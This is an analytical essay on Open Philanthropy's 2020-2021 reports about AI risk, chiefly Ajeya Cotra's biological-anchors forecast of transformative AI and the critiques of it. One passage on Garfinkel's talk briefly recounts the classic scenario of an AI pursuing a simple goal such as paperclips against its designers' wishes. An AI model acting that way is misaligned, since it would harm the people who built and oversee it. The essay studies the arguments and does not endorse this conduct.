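# Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations on AI risk, 2020 to 2021: the reports, their reviewers and the demand for written argument

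## The complaint about unwritten arguments and the research programme that followed

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organization based in San Francisco that advises donors on where their money can do the most good. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It recommended well over $100 million in grants in 2018 and over $200 million in each of the next two years, for causes including farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, pandemic preparedness and the risks of advanced AI. In 2020 and 2021 its staff published six long reports on the premises behind its concern about AI: when very capable AI might arrive, whether it could multiply economic growth, and whether it might seek power over people. The organization called such research "worldview investigations", meaning attempts to write down and test debatable beliefs on which its choice of causes depends.

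The belief that most needed such treatment dated from 2016, when co-founder Holden Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority. He described the change in his view of the subject's importance as fairly dramatic in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the probability of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. The term means AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the figure at 1% or more. Without this belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of the organization's causes, but a lower priority.

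His reasons were hard for others to check. He put little weight on surveys of AI researchers, because he thought most respondents answered off the cuff, and he found few trends worth extrapolating. He relied more on long technical discussions with three young machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were close friends of his and, he acknowledged, not a representative sample. His view rested, in his words, on "a large number of undocumented conversations", and he did not expect the post to convince many readers.

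The beliefs of Karnofsky and his colleagues mattered outside Open Philanthropy because it was the leading funder of work on AI risk. It also supported 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which builds up a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Both organizations recommended careers in AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander, discussing one of the reports in *Biological Anchors*, judged it "likely to affect millions of dollars in funding". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that he believed Open Philanthropy had reached bad forecasts by invalid means and that these forecasts controlled funding. He invited readers to refute him, and one commenter replied that the reports were meant to advance public discussion,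 not to promote a position. However, in a 2024 list of staff writings on AI, Open Philanthropy denied having any institutional view on AI and noted that its programme staff often disagree.

### Garfinkel's complaint

The best-known statement of the complaint came from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute who wanted more work on AI. His 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, started from an argument that many in the audience accepted: the long-term future matters most, technology will reshape it, and AI is the technology most likely to do so. Garfinkel granted nearly all of this but said that justifying work on AI also requires showing that present action can make a lasting and foreseeable difference. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the importance of industry, he argued, could have done very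 little to make industrialization turn out well for people today.

Garfinkel considered three ways work on AI might help: preventing AI from setting off a war between great powers, influencing decisions that then become permanent, and preventing accidents. His sharpest remarks were about accidents, where the main sources were Yudkowsky's essays and *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the standard story, one AI system leaps far ahead of everything else, receives a simple goal such as making paperclips, and pursues it at the expense of everything its designers cared about. Garfinkel doubted that one system would leap so far ahead. He also pointed out that in machine learning a system's goals and abilities usually take shape together during training, and that trained systems already handle tasks nobody can specify exactly, such as recognizing a face.

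Garfinkel made the complaint at greater length in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in July 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He said that some newer arguments seemed more plausible to him than Bostrom's, but that many of them came down to "a couple of blog posts". If the whole case rested on those, he would not feel comfortable urging people to put millions of dollars into the field or to change careers for it, both of which were happening. He was most uneasy about people being told to switch when they were naturally inclined towards other valuable work, such as preventing pandemics.

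Garfinkel still thought that AI safety and governance research with a long-term aim deserved at least five times the budget of *The Boss Baby*, a 2017 animated film. At the end of the interview he said that more money had gone into the film than had ever gone into the field. He was unsure how the field ranked against the best alternatives, such as work on nuclear war, and he had cut his estimate of the danger from accidents roughly tenfold. In a written question-and-answer session that month, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%, which he thought more than enough to justify a lot of work.

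The complaint has several parts, and a remedy for one of them may leave the others untouched.

Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that much of the case for concern about AI risk existed only in people's heads or in private Google documents. Someone who spotted a gap in an argument might say nothing, assuming that a document somewhere dealt with it, and others then took the silence as a sign that experts had vetted the argument. Garfinkel wanted more people to write up their own version of the case, and thought a 20-page post might well be better than a 10-page one.

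An argument can still be vague after it is written down. *Superintelligence* is a full-length book, but Garfinkel objected that arguments of its kind relied on imprecise concepts such as "optimization power", "general intelligence" and "goals". He compared the problem to Zeno's ancient proof that motion is impossible. Everyone could see that the conclusion was false, but by Garfinkel's account nobody could explain the error clearly until mathematicians had developed better concepts. He did not think he had refuted the claim that AI is dangerous, just as finding a doubtful assumption in a proof does not refute the theorem.

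Garfinkel also complained of a shortage of qualified critics. Many AI researchers dismissed the worry, but hardly any had written a point-by-point account of where the arguments went wrong. He named the economist Robin Hanson and the researchers Katja Grace and Brian Tomasik as exceptions. In the question-and-answer session, Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, objected that he and others on the forum LessWrong had seen many of the problems. Garfinkel agreed that he had not been the first to notice them. The complaint seems right to me only in a weaker form, that good criticism existed but had surprisingly little influence.

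Finally, people had moved away from the old arguments before anyone had worked out new ones at comparable length. In 2018 Garfinkel called this danger "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, he argued, someone should check whether the interest depends on those reasons. His main example two years later was *What Failure Looks Like*, a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Hanson read it as a claim about principal–agent problems, which arise when a person delegates a task to someone with different interests. He objected that economists had not found these problems to get worse as the agent gets smarter. Christiano replied, but the exchange ended without a resolution. Garfinkel thought somebody should have settled the matter by going through the economic literature. It is less certain how far opinion had drifted. One participant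 in the 2020 session recalled that the main positions were already recognizable in 2016, and suspected that the balance had changed more because newcomers arrived than because people changed their minds.

### The programme

Open Philanthropy announced its worldview investigations in the spring of 2019, more than a year before the interview with Garfinkel appeared, so the programme was not a response to it. Garfinkel's 2018 talk came before the announcement, but there is no sign that it prompted the work. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky presented the programme as part of deciding how to divide money among causes. Staff would identify debatable beliefs that drove those decisions, examine the arguments for and against them, and write documents that made the organization's views more precise and easier for outsiders to criticize. His example was the 2016 claim about transformative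 AI by 2036.

By 2021 Karnofsky was defending the idea that this might be the most important century in history, largely because of AI. He later gave a franker account of the motive for the research in *AI Timelines*. He recalled that he and his colleagues had first tried discussing the idea with AI researchers and economists, but had not stated it clearly enough for anyone to refute. They had picked up most of the arguments from other people and had not checked some factual points that they expected to hold. His description of their own work is close to Garfinkel's complaint.

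Open Philanthropy had hired five research staff in 2018 and made the programme a major priority for its new analysts, under Nick Beckstead. The target for 2020 was fairly thorough write-ups of one or two beliefs, not necessarily fit to publish. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky reported that the work had proved significantly harder than expected, though he had already expected it to be hard. The questions didn't fall within any single field, so an analyst had to learn several literatures without hope of becoming expert in them, spend a lot of time getting comments from experts, and keep deciding which sub-questions to treat thoroughly and which to skim. The team had started on several questions about AI risk but had dropped all except whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades. Three drafts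 were well advanced. Only one new person, Tom Davidson, had joined for this work, and Karnofsky called it "a very hard area to hire for".

So the programme first studied when AI would arrive and put off the question at the centre of Garfinkel's complaint, which was why AI would be dangerous. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed four published reports, none of which was about the dangers of AI. A fuller assessment of the risks was among the next tasks.

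By the end of 2021 the list stood as follows:

- 2020: David Roodman, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Roodman models the long history of world output and projects it forward.
- 2020: Joe Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith compares four ways of estimating the figure.
- September 2020: Ajeya Cotra, *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and when someone could afford it.
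- 2021: Tom Davidson, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*. Davidson asks what to expect of AI from little more than the length of the search for it and the effort spent so far.
- 2021: Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith breaks the case for catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability.
- 2021: Tom Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Davidson tests the idea of very fast growth against economic history and theory.

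Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote all six reports. The organization asked outsiders for reviews: machine learning researchers for Cotra's report, economists for the one on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability and uncertainty for the one on priors. Karnofsky listed the gaps in this coverage. Roodman's report had no review of its own. Carlsmith's report on the brain drew on more than 20 published conversations with experts, but it went through review before the organization had a process for publishing the results. Garfinkel himself later reviewed the report on power-seeking.

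Cotra writes in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she did most of her work between about May 2019 and July 2020. Garfinkel recorded his interview about a year before its release, so he was describing the shortage of written argument at roughly the time Cotra was starting to address part of it, and listeners heard him as she was finishing.

In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, Luke Muehlhauser (2022), who worked at Open Philanthropy, counted about 1,185 pages in the five reports on timelines and growth, and about 90 in the report on power-seeking. He argued that one-off papers of under 100 pages rarely go deep enough to persuade anyone or to support later work. A commenter replied that a series of short papers lets outsiders find mistakes sooner. This is a reasonable objection, since one purpose of the programme was to make criticism easier.

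### Different events under similar names

The reports forecast different things, which is easy to miss when their probabilities are listed together. In 2016 Karnofsky had defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. The first was to do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. The second was to do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages as of 2016. The third was for an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive the transition itself.

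Readers tended to imagine "transformative AI" as a smaller change than Open Philanthropy meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed loose talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or the world wars.

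Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do rather than by its effect on the world. For Davidson, it is a program, or set of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. AGI in this sense would very probably be transformative, but a system could also transform the world without being AGI, for example by greatly accelerating one important science while being useless at most jobs. If the two arrive at different times, transformative AI should therefore come first, so the probability of AGI by a given year will tend to understate the probability of transformative AI by that year.

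Cotra's forecast uses an economic definition of transformative AI, which Simon and Vasco quote in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. The AI must raise the growth rate of the world economy to 20–30% a year if people use it everywhere it would be profitable. A system could therefore meet the definition before it was widely deployed and before any growth showed up in the statistics. Davidson's report on explosive growth, by contrast, is about actual growth of more than 30% a year. Carlsmith's report on the brain gives no dates, and his report on power-seeking ends with the probability of a catastrophe.

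Karnofsky put several of these results into one table under the heading of transformative AI and noted that he was simplifying. He expected the mismatch to make his figures too low, if anything, and did not think it a major issue. Simon and Vasco found his overall forecast reasonable but asked for a sharper definition, so that events could confirm or refute the forecast. Garfinkel doubted that the concept was fit for the purpose at all. He wrote that even with a video recording of the future, he might struggle to name the decade in which AI had matched the industrial revolution. That revolution stood out for unusually large changes in several important trends, above all the growth of output per person. AI might bring no such clear change, since growth might not rise much and the share of people in work might fall only slowly.

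### Four tests

The parts of the complaint, together with the aims that Karnofsky set for the programme, give four tests to apply to the reports.

An argument should state its premises explicitly, so that a reader can find the assumption the conclusion depends on and see what happens to the conclusion without it. A probability attached to a vague event would not meet this standard.

A few months after releasing her draft, Cotra distinguished three kinds of disagreement in *AMA Ajeya Cotra researcher at Open Phil*. Critics can often settle disagreements about facts with better data, and disagreements about a model's structure with a better model. The third kind is a difference of intuition about how much weight each consideration deserves. She thought that most large and lasting disagreements about AI were of this third kind, and that these were the slowest to resolve. A report can therefore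 publish every number and still depend on judgements that outsiders cannot check.

It matters whether qualified critics replied in public and whether the author answered them. Private comments improve a draft, but readers can't tell from them whether anyone competent has objected.

Karnofsky wrote in 2019 that changing minds, either at Open Philanthropy or among people who disagreed with it, would be a major benefit of the investigations. He also thought that scrutiny could be useful where a belief survived it. In that case, evidence of its effect would be a revised estimate, a corrected argument or a grant that somebody would otherwise not have made.

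## A quantitative model: dating transformative AI from the computation done by brains

Ajeya Cotra's forecast depends on how much computation the human brain does, and she took much of her estimate from her colleague Joe Carlsmith. In his 2020 report on the brain, Carlsmith asked how fast a computer would have to run to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He expressed speed in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. He compared four methods:

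- The mechanistic method adds up the cost of modelling the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If it takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model each signal, the total comes to about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain.
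- The limit method starts from energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, 20 watts pays for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, this is also a ceiling on the brain's FLOP per second.
- The communication method compares how much information neurons can send one another with how much computers can move around.

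Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to perform the tasks the brain does, and he gave a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹, a million times as much. He noted that he was not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists had no consensus on the question. He added that none of the methods finds the minimum computation needed, because a machine might perform the same tasks with less computation than the brain uses. A fast enough computer would also need the right software, which may be very hard to create.

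### The cost of training

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them by hand. They run a neural network on a huge number of examples and adjust it slightly after each batch, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore asked when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), by which she meant a single model, many copies of which could together transform the economy.

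She first asked how much computation the training would take if researchers had only the methods of 2020 and two to five years to design the system. She then asked when better methods, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets would bring that much computation within reach.

In this model, computation is the main obstacle to transformative AI. The research group Epoch AI gave some reasons for this assumption in a summary of the draft. Many of the designs behind recent successes were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. Computation is also easier to measure than data or algorithms, which have no standard unit.

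Cotra put most of her weight on a family of estimates that treat the future system as a larger version of the neural networks of 2020. They all use one formula:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person processes in one second. A language model processes about three or four words in a subjective second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She raised it to 10¹⁶ for the model because she expected the designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain.

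P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Cotra derived it from F. Typical networks did 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input, and she guessed that a transformative model would need to process 0.1 to 10 a second to keep up with human speech and reaction times. Her distribution centres on 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

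The model must see K × P^α examples, where P is its number of parameters. Cotra estimated α at about 0.8, based on theory and experiments with existing networks, which means the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. In an example in the draft, she set K at 1,700.

H, the horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but it might be years for running a company, because a bad decision can look good for a long time. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

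Cotra's argument for long horizons begins with how slowly neural networks learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its largest language model in 2020, on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, and it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could write a training algorithm that good by hand, so they would have to train a model to be good at learning, a technique called meta-learning. Evolution probably gave animals this ability over a great many generations, each lasting months or years, so the naive guess is that it would also take months or years of experience in training to tell a better learner from a worse one.

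There are several ways to train a model for long tasks without waiting for each outcome. People can reward behaviour that usually turns out well, as adults praise children for doing their homework. A model can learn a long chain of reasoning as a series of short steps. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game DOTA became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around twenty, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

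Cotra used a small calculation to show how much depends on the last of these possibilities. Suppose a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks lasting 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knew which share was closer to the truth. Cotra reported that different intuitions about this question were an important reason why the people she had talked to disagreed about when transformative AI would come.

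She divided the range into three to handle the uncertainty. Short horizons run from a second to about 17 minutes, medium horizons from about 17 minutes to about a week and a half, and long horizons from about nine hours to 32 years. The medium and long ranges overlap as the draft describes them.

### Six anchors and a reserve

Three other anchors use biology in a different way. The table lists all six, from least to most computation, with the median each one implies and the probability Cotra gave it.

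| Anchor | Where the number comes from | Median training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation done by one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | about 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Formula above, typical horizon about 32 seconds | about 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Formula above, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome and a horizon of years | about 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
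| Neural network, medium horizon | Formula above, typical horizon about 9 hours | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Formula above, typical horizon about a year | about 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons | about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | All six anchors are too low | above the evolution anchor | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, a factor she called "somewhat arbitrary", because existing systems already needed many human lifetimes of experience and babies may be born with some knowledge that a network would have to learn. She also drew on Paul Christiano's comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts, which found that the inventions typically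 cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

Even after this adjustment, the lifetime anchor implied a fair chance that some company could already have trained a transformative model. DeepMind had spent roughly a million dollars and used roughly 10²³ FLOP on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Many companies could have spent far more, but none had produced anything transformative. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon one, and raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

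At the other end, the evolution anchor multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first nervous systems by the rate of computation across all animals at a typical moment. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at once and that the average one was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. She acknowledged that researchers could probably improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations, but she didn't lower the figure, partly because it might have left out some of the computation involved and partly because she had spent the least time on this anchor.

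The genome anchor rests on the fact that evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through brains, and the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. If training must find only that much information, it needs far fewer examples. Cotra was sceptical. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, and she guessed that a model no bigger than a mouse's brain might learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. If the genome anchor were right, training that model should have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, yet researchers had tried to build such quick learners and had not succeeded. Training an ordinary network of that size would have cost about $200 million by her estimate, which nobody had much reason to spend on learning video games. The draft's calculation of the $200 million figure gives the number of parameters as 10¹¹, but the answer is correct only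 for the 3 billion parameters that Cotra assumes a few lines earlier.

Cotra presented the weights as judgements. She thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less computation, would be enough. She could see how someone might say a third, but not much less. She could defend 25% for the reserve instead of 10%, but did not see how anyone would defend 50%. Her main reason was that machines had already matched some abilities that evolution had strongly selected for, such as recognizing objects, with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolutionary history.

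### From computation to a date

The second half of the model projects three trends from 2025 to 2100. Each makes a given training run easier to afford:

- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of about a million.
- The budget for the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. As Epoch AI explained, Cotra based this ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

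For example, the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, has a typical horizon of about 32,000 seconds. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, K × P^α comes to about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. Multiplying 10¹⁶ FLOP per second by 32,000 seconds and by the number of examples gives about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. This calculation uses one central value for each input, whereas Cotra used a full distribution for each and got a lower median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

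In 2020 a dollar bought, on an optimistic estimate, about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training run would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, more than 3,000 times the annual output of the world. To bring the cost down to one per cent of American output, about $200 billion, better algorithms and cheaper hardware must together cut it by a factor of about 1.5 million, which means halving it between 20 and 21 times. If each of the two trends halves the cost every two and a half years, this takes about 26 years and the date is 2046. If algorithms improve at the slower end of Cotra's range, the date is 2048. The budget would have reached its ceiling by then, since even $200 million in 2025 grows to $200 billion by 2045 at the assumed pace. Economic growth would raise the ceiling and bring the date forward by a year or so.

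By the same arithmetic, a tenfold increase in the computation required delays the date by about four years once spending has reached its ceiling. The long-horizon anchor gives a date around 2060 on this simplified calculation. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Cotra assumed, the delay is seven or eight years, because the model would both do more work per second and have more parameters to train. Carlsmith's uncertainty about the brain's computation covered several factors of ten.

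Cotra repeated the calculation for every anchor and every year, using the full distributions, and combined the results with her weights. According to Epoch AI, the model gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. It had not reached 90% by 2100, partly because Cotra assumed that if all six anchors were too low, transformative AI would not arrive this century. She rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and later moved it earlier.

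These are probabilities that somebody could afford one way of building transformative AI. In a passage that Karnofsky later quoted, Cotra explained that they are probably too high for the next few years, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays even when the computation is affordable. She thought they were probably too low for dates such as 2075, because researchers would probably have found a different and cheaper way by then. She considered it reasonable to treat the output as a rough central estimate, but admitted that this combined many considerations that a fully transparent analysis would keep separate.

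### How to combine the anchors

David Roodman, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, reviewed an early version in April 2020, three months before the date on the draft. Open Philanthropy later added his comments to its public folder of reviews. The other critics discussed below, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, published their objections on their own initiative.

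Roodman objected mainly to Cotra's method of combining the anchors, which was to take a weighted average of their six distributions. He called this pragmatic and humble but thought it threw information away. He argued that all the anchors are attempts to measure the same quantity, the computation needed for transformative AI. Under Bayesian probability, someone with several uncertain measurements of one quantity should multiply the distributions together and rescale the result so that the total probability is one.

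The two procedures can give very different answers. Suppose there are only two anchors, the lifetime anchor centred on 10²⁸ FLOP and the evolution anchor centred on 10⁴¹, and both are bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale. Averaging them produces two humps, with little probability in between if the curves are narrow. Multiplying them produces a single hump at about 3 × 10³⁴, where both anchors put little probability. Roodman noticed this odd result himself and explained it as the least unlikely value given everything one knows.

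Readers who discussed the review replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system will look like, not measurements of this kind. Either short horizons will be enough or they won't, and multiplying the two possibilities together describes neither. Cotra's wording supports this view, since she asks which hypothesis is most likely to give the smallest sufficient amount of computation and assigns each a probability. Five of the six anchors also start from the same estimate of the brain's speed, so multiplying them as if they were independent would count that estimate five times.

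The readers seem to be right about the formula, but their reply does not answer Roodman's further point. He wanted a single model that would explain why the anchors differ so much. In the model he proposed, training happens on two levels. An individual network learns, as an animal does while growing up, and researchers search through possible designs, as evolution did. The lifetime anchor counts only the first level, while the evolution anchor counts both. A model with both levels would need an estimate of how much of evolution's work human researchers can skip. Cotra's weights imply an answer, but the draft does not argue for it directly.

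### Whether brains are evidence at all

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay published in December 2021. It is an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with a series of forecasters, the last of them called "OpenPhil".

Yudkowsky regarded Cotra's draft as a third attempt to forecast AI from a biological quantity. In the first, in 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate that the brain does about 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010 and that AI as capable as people would follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but the AI did not follow. In the second, from about 2006, an unnamed forecaster added up the computation done by evolution, got about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AI was very far off. Yudkowsky did not think that wide error bars or several parallel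 estimates would fix the method.

His central argument is that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power each level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but nobody can plot the other two, and the brain provides only one data point, about a process very different from engineering. He compared the method to noting that the brain uses 20 watts and concluding that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. This comparison looks absurd, he argued, only because people know something about how brains and chips use energy. If they knew as much about how brains and future AI systems use computation, comparing their computation would look equally useless.

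Yudkowsky also thought that such estimates would predictably be too high, because as knowledge accumulates, researchers find ways of building a mind that need less computation. In 2006 the only method whose computation anyone could estimate was repeating evolution. By 2020 it was training an enormous neural network, which takes far less. If transformative AI were still 30 years away, researchers would have that long to find a method that needs even less.

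Cotra did include progress in algorithms, which she modelled as halving the required computation every two or three years. Yudkowsky objected that a steady rate cannot represent this kind of change. At that rate, methods would have become only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher with the techniques of 2006 and 50 times the computing power should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. Yudkowsky found this incredible. This is his most specific objection, and Karnofsky's reply does not address it. Cotra's draft does distinguish gradual improvement from breakthroughs that make infeasible tasks feasible, but the evidence for her rate of improvement comes from tasks that were feasible all along.

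Finally, he pointed to the joke that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, known as Platt's law after the writer Charles Platt. Cotra's 2020 draft fit this pattern, with a median of 2050 for transformative AI.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky had already conceded most of the weaknesses that critics had raised. He thought it almost certain that nobody would build transformative AI in the way the model describes, by one giant training run on very long tasks. He expected more limited systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become more general. He also agreed that computing power was probably not the only obstacle, and that the model leaves out factors that are sure to matter.

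He used the model to set limits on reasonable opinion. He thought that by 2060 it would probably be affordable to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once, and that researchers would have had 40 years to solve everything else. He gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by then, and would be mildly surprised if it had not. He could sympathize with someone who said 25% or 75%, but not with figures outside that range. He put the probability at two in three by 2100, when developers could afford to repeat all of evolution's computation. He thought the probability by 2036 was at least 10%, and that a figure above 50% was hard to defend.

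In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky applied this reading to Yudkowsky's essay. He quoted Cotra's argument that by the time developers can afford one expensive way of building transformative AI, somebody will probably have used it or a cheaper one. On this argument, a new kind of AI would make the forecast too late but not worthless. He thought Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption that Cotra's draft does not make, namely that developers will use today's methods.

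In response to the comparison with watts, he said he would take an energy-based forecast seriously if AI had improved steadily as its energy use rose, if machines had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's energy use, and if no better measure were available. He said most of this was true of computation. On Platt's law, he noted that the model did not lead everyone to the same answer, since his own median was 40 years away and other people who had studied the report had medians of 15 years or less. He also defended Moravec, arguing that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, a forecast of 2010 to 2020 made in 1988 was far better than the common view that the subject was not worth thinking about.

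The idea of an upper limit narrows the dispute to whether the computation-heavy route would work at all. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and thought the route probably would not work. He expected that a GPT-type network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something not too different from GPT, with enough computation and decades of further innovation, was a strong contender. He called this claim "tentative and probably true", the opposite of Yudkowsky's verdict. Neither offered much evidence on this point in the exchange, although most of their disagreement about method depends on it.

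One reader of Karnofsky's reply also argued that evolution and human research follow such different paths that the computation used by one is a poor guide to the computation needed by the other. Karnofsky answered that he was only guessing that human researchers would need no more computation than evolution did, and that this guess doesn't require the two processes to be nearly so similar. Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, written in April 2022, later won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Lin questioned whether the designs of 2022 would scale up to AGI. She also pointed out that nobody knows how to define a set of possible algorithms that both contains a solution and is practical to search. Evolution had such a set in the genomes that grow into animals. Without one, all the computation in evolutionary history might not be enough, in which case the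 evolution anchor would not be an upper limit.

Another reader thought that training data and realistic practice environments could be a tighter constraint than computation. GPT-3's developers were fortunate that people had already written vast amounts of text. Someone else replied that a company spending $10 billion on one training run could spend another $1 billion on data, employing 2,000 professionals at $100,000 a year for five years to collect examples and build environments. The reader who had raised the concern doubted that this would work for the hardest tasks, where the difficulty is knowing what data would teach the skill.

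Karnofsky's defence answers the charge that the draft ignores new methods, but it treats the model's date as an upper limit, which supports weaker conclusions than a median does. If the model shows when an expensive method becomes affordable, it gives a reason to doubt that transformative AI will take much longer than that, but no particular reason to name 2050 as the most likely time. To treat 2050 as a central estimate, Cotra had to assume that the chance of a cheaper route roughly cancels the chance of unexpected obstacles, and the model calculates neither chance.

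If brains are no guide to when AGI will arrive, it is hard to see how Yudkowsky could know that a forecast based on them is too late. Later in the dialogue he has "OpenPhil" make this objection and grants that there is some justice in it. He replies that the method, on its own terms, provides very little information about the date, and that he expects AGI sooner because of his own view of AI, which does not come from the method.

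### The assumptions that drive the date

Nostalgebraist accepted more of the framework than Yudkowsky did and asked which parts produced the answer. Scott Alexander describes this critique, published by September 2022, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue, in the sense that computation would keep getting cheaper at a steady rate. If that continues long enough, somebody will be able to afford any amount of computation, including all of evolution's. On this view, the detailed discussion of brains, genomes and worms adds less than it appears to.

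Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that a model can still be useful once they are granted. That is fair, but a meteor is unlikely, whereas nobody knew in 2020 whether hardware prices would keep halving for decades. If Moore's law ends and hardware stops getting cheaper, all further progress in the medium-horizon calculation above has to come from algorithms. The date for this anchor, the most heavily weighted one, then moves back about 25 years, from about 2046 to the early 2070s, provided that algorithms run into no limit of their own.

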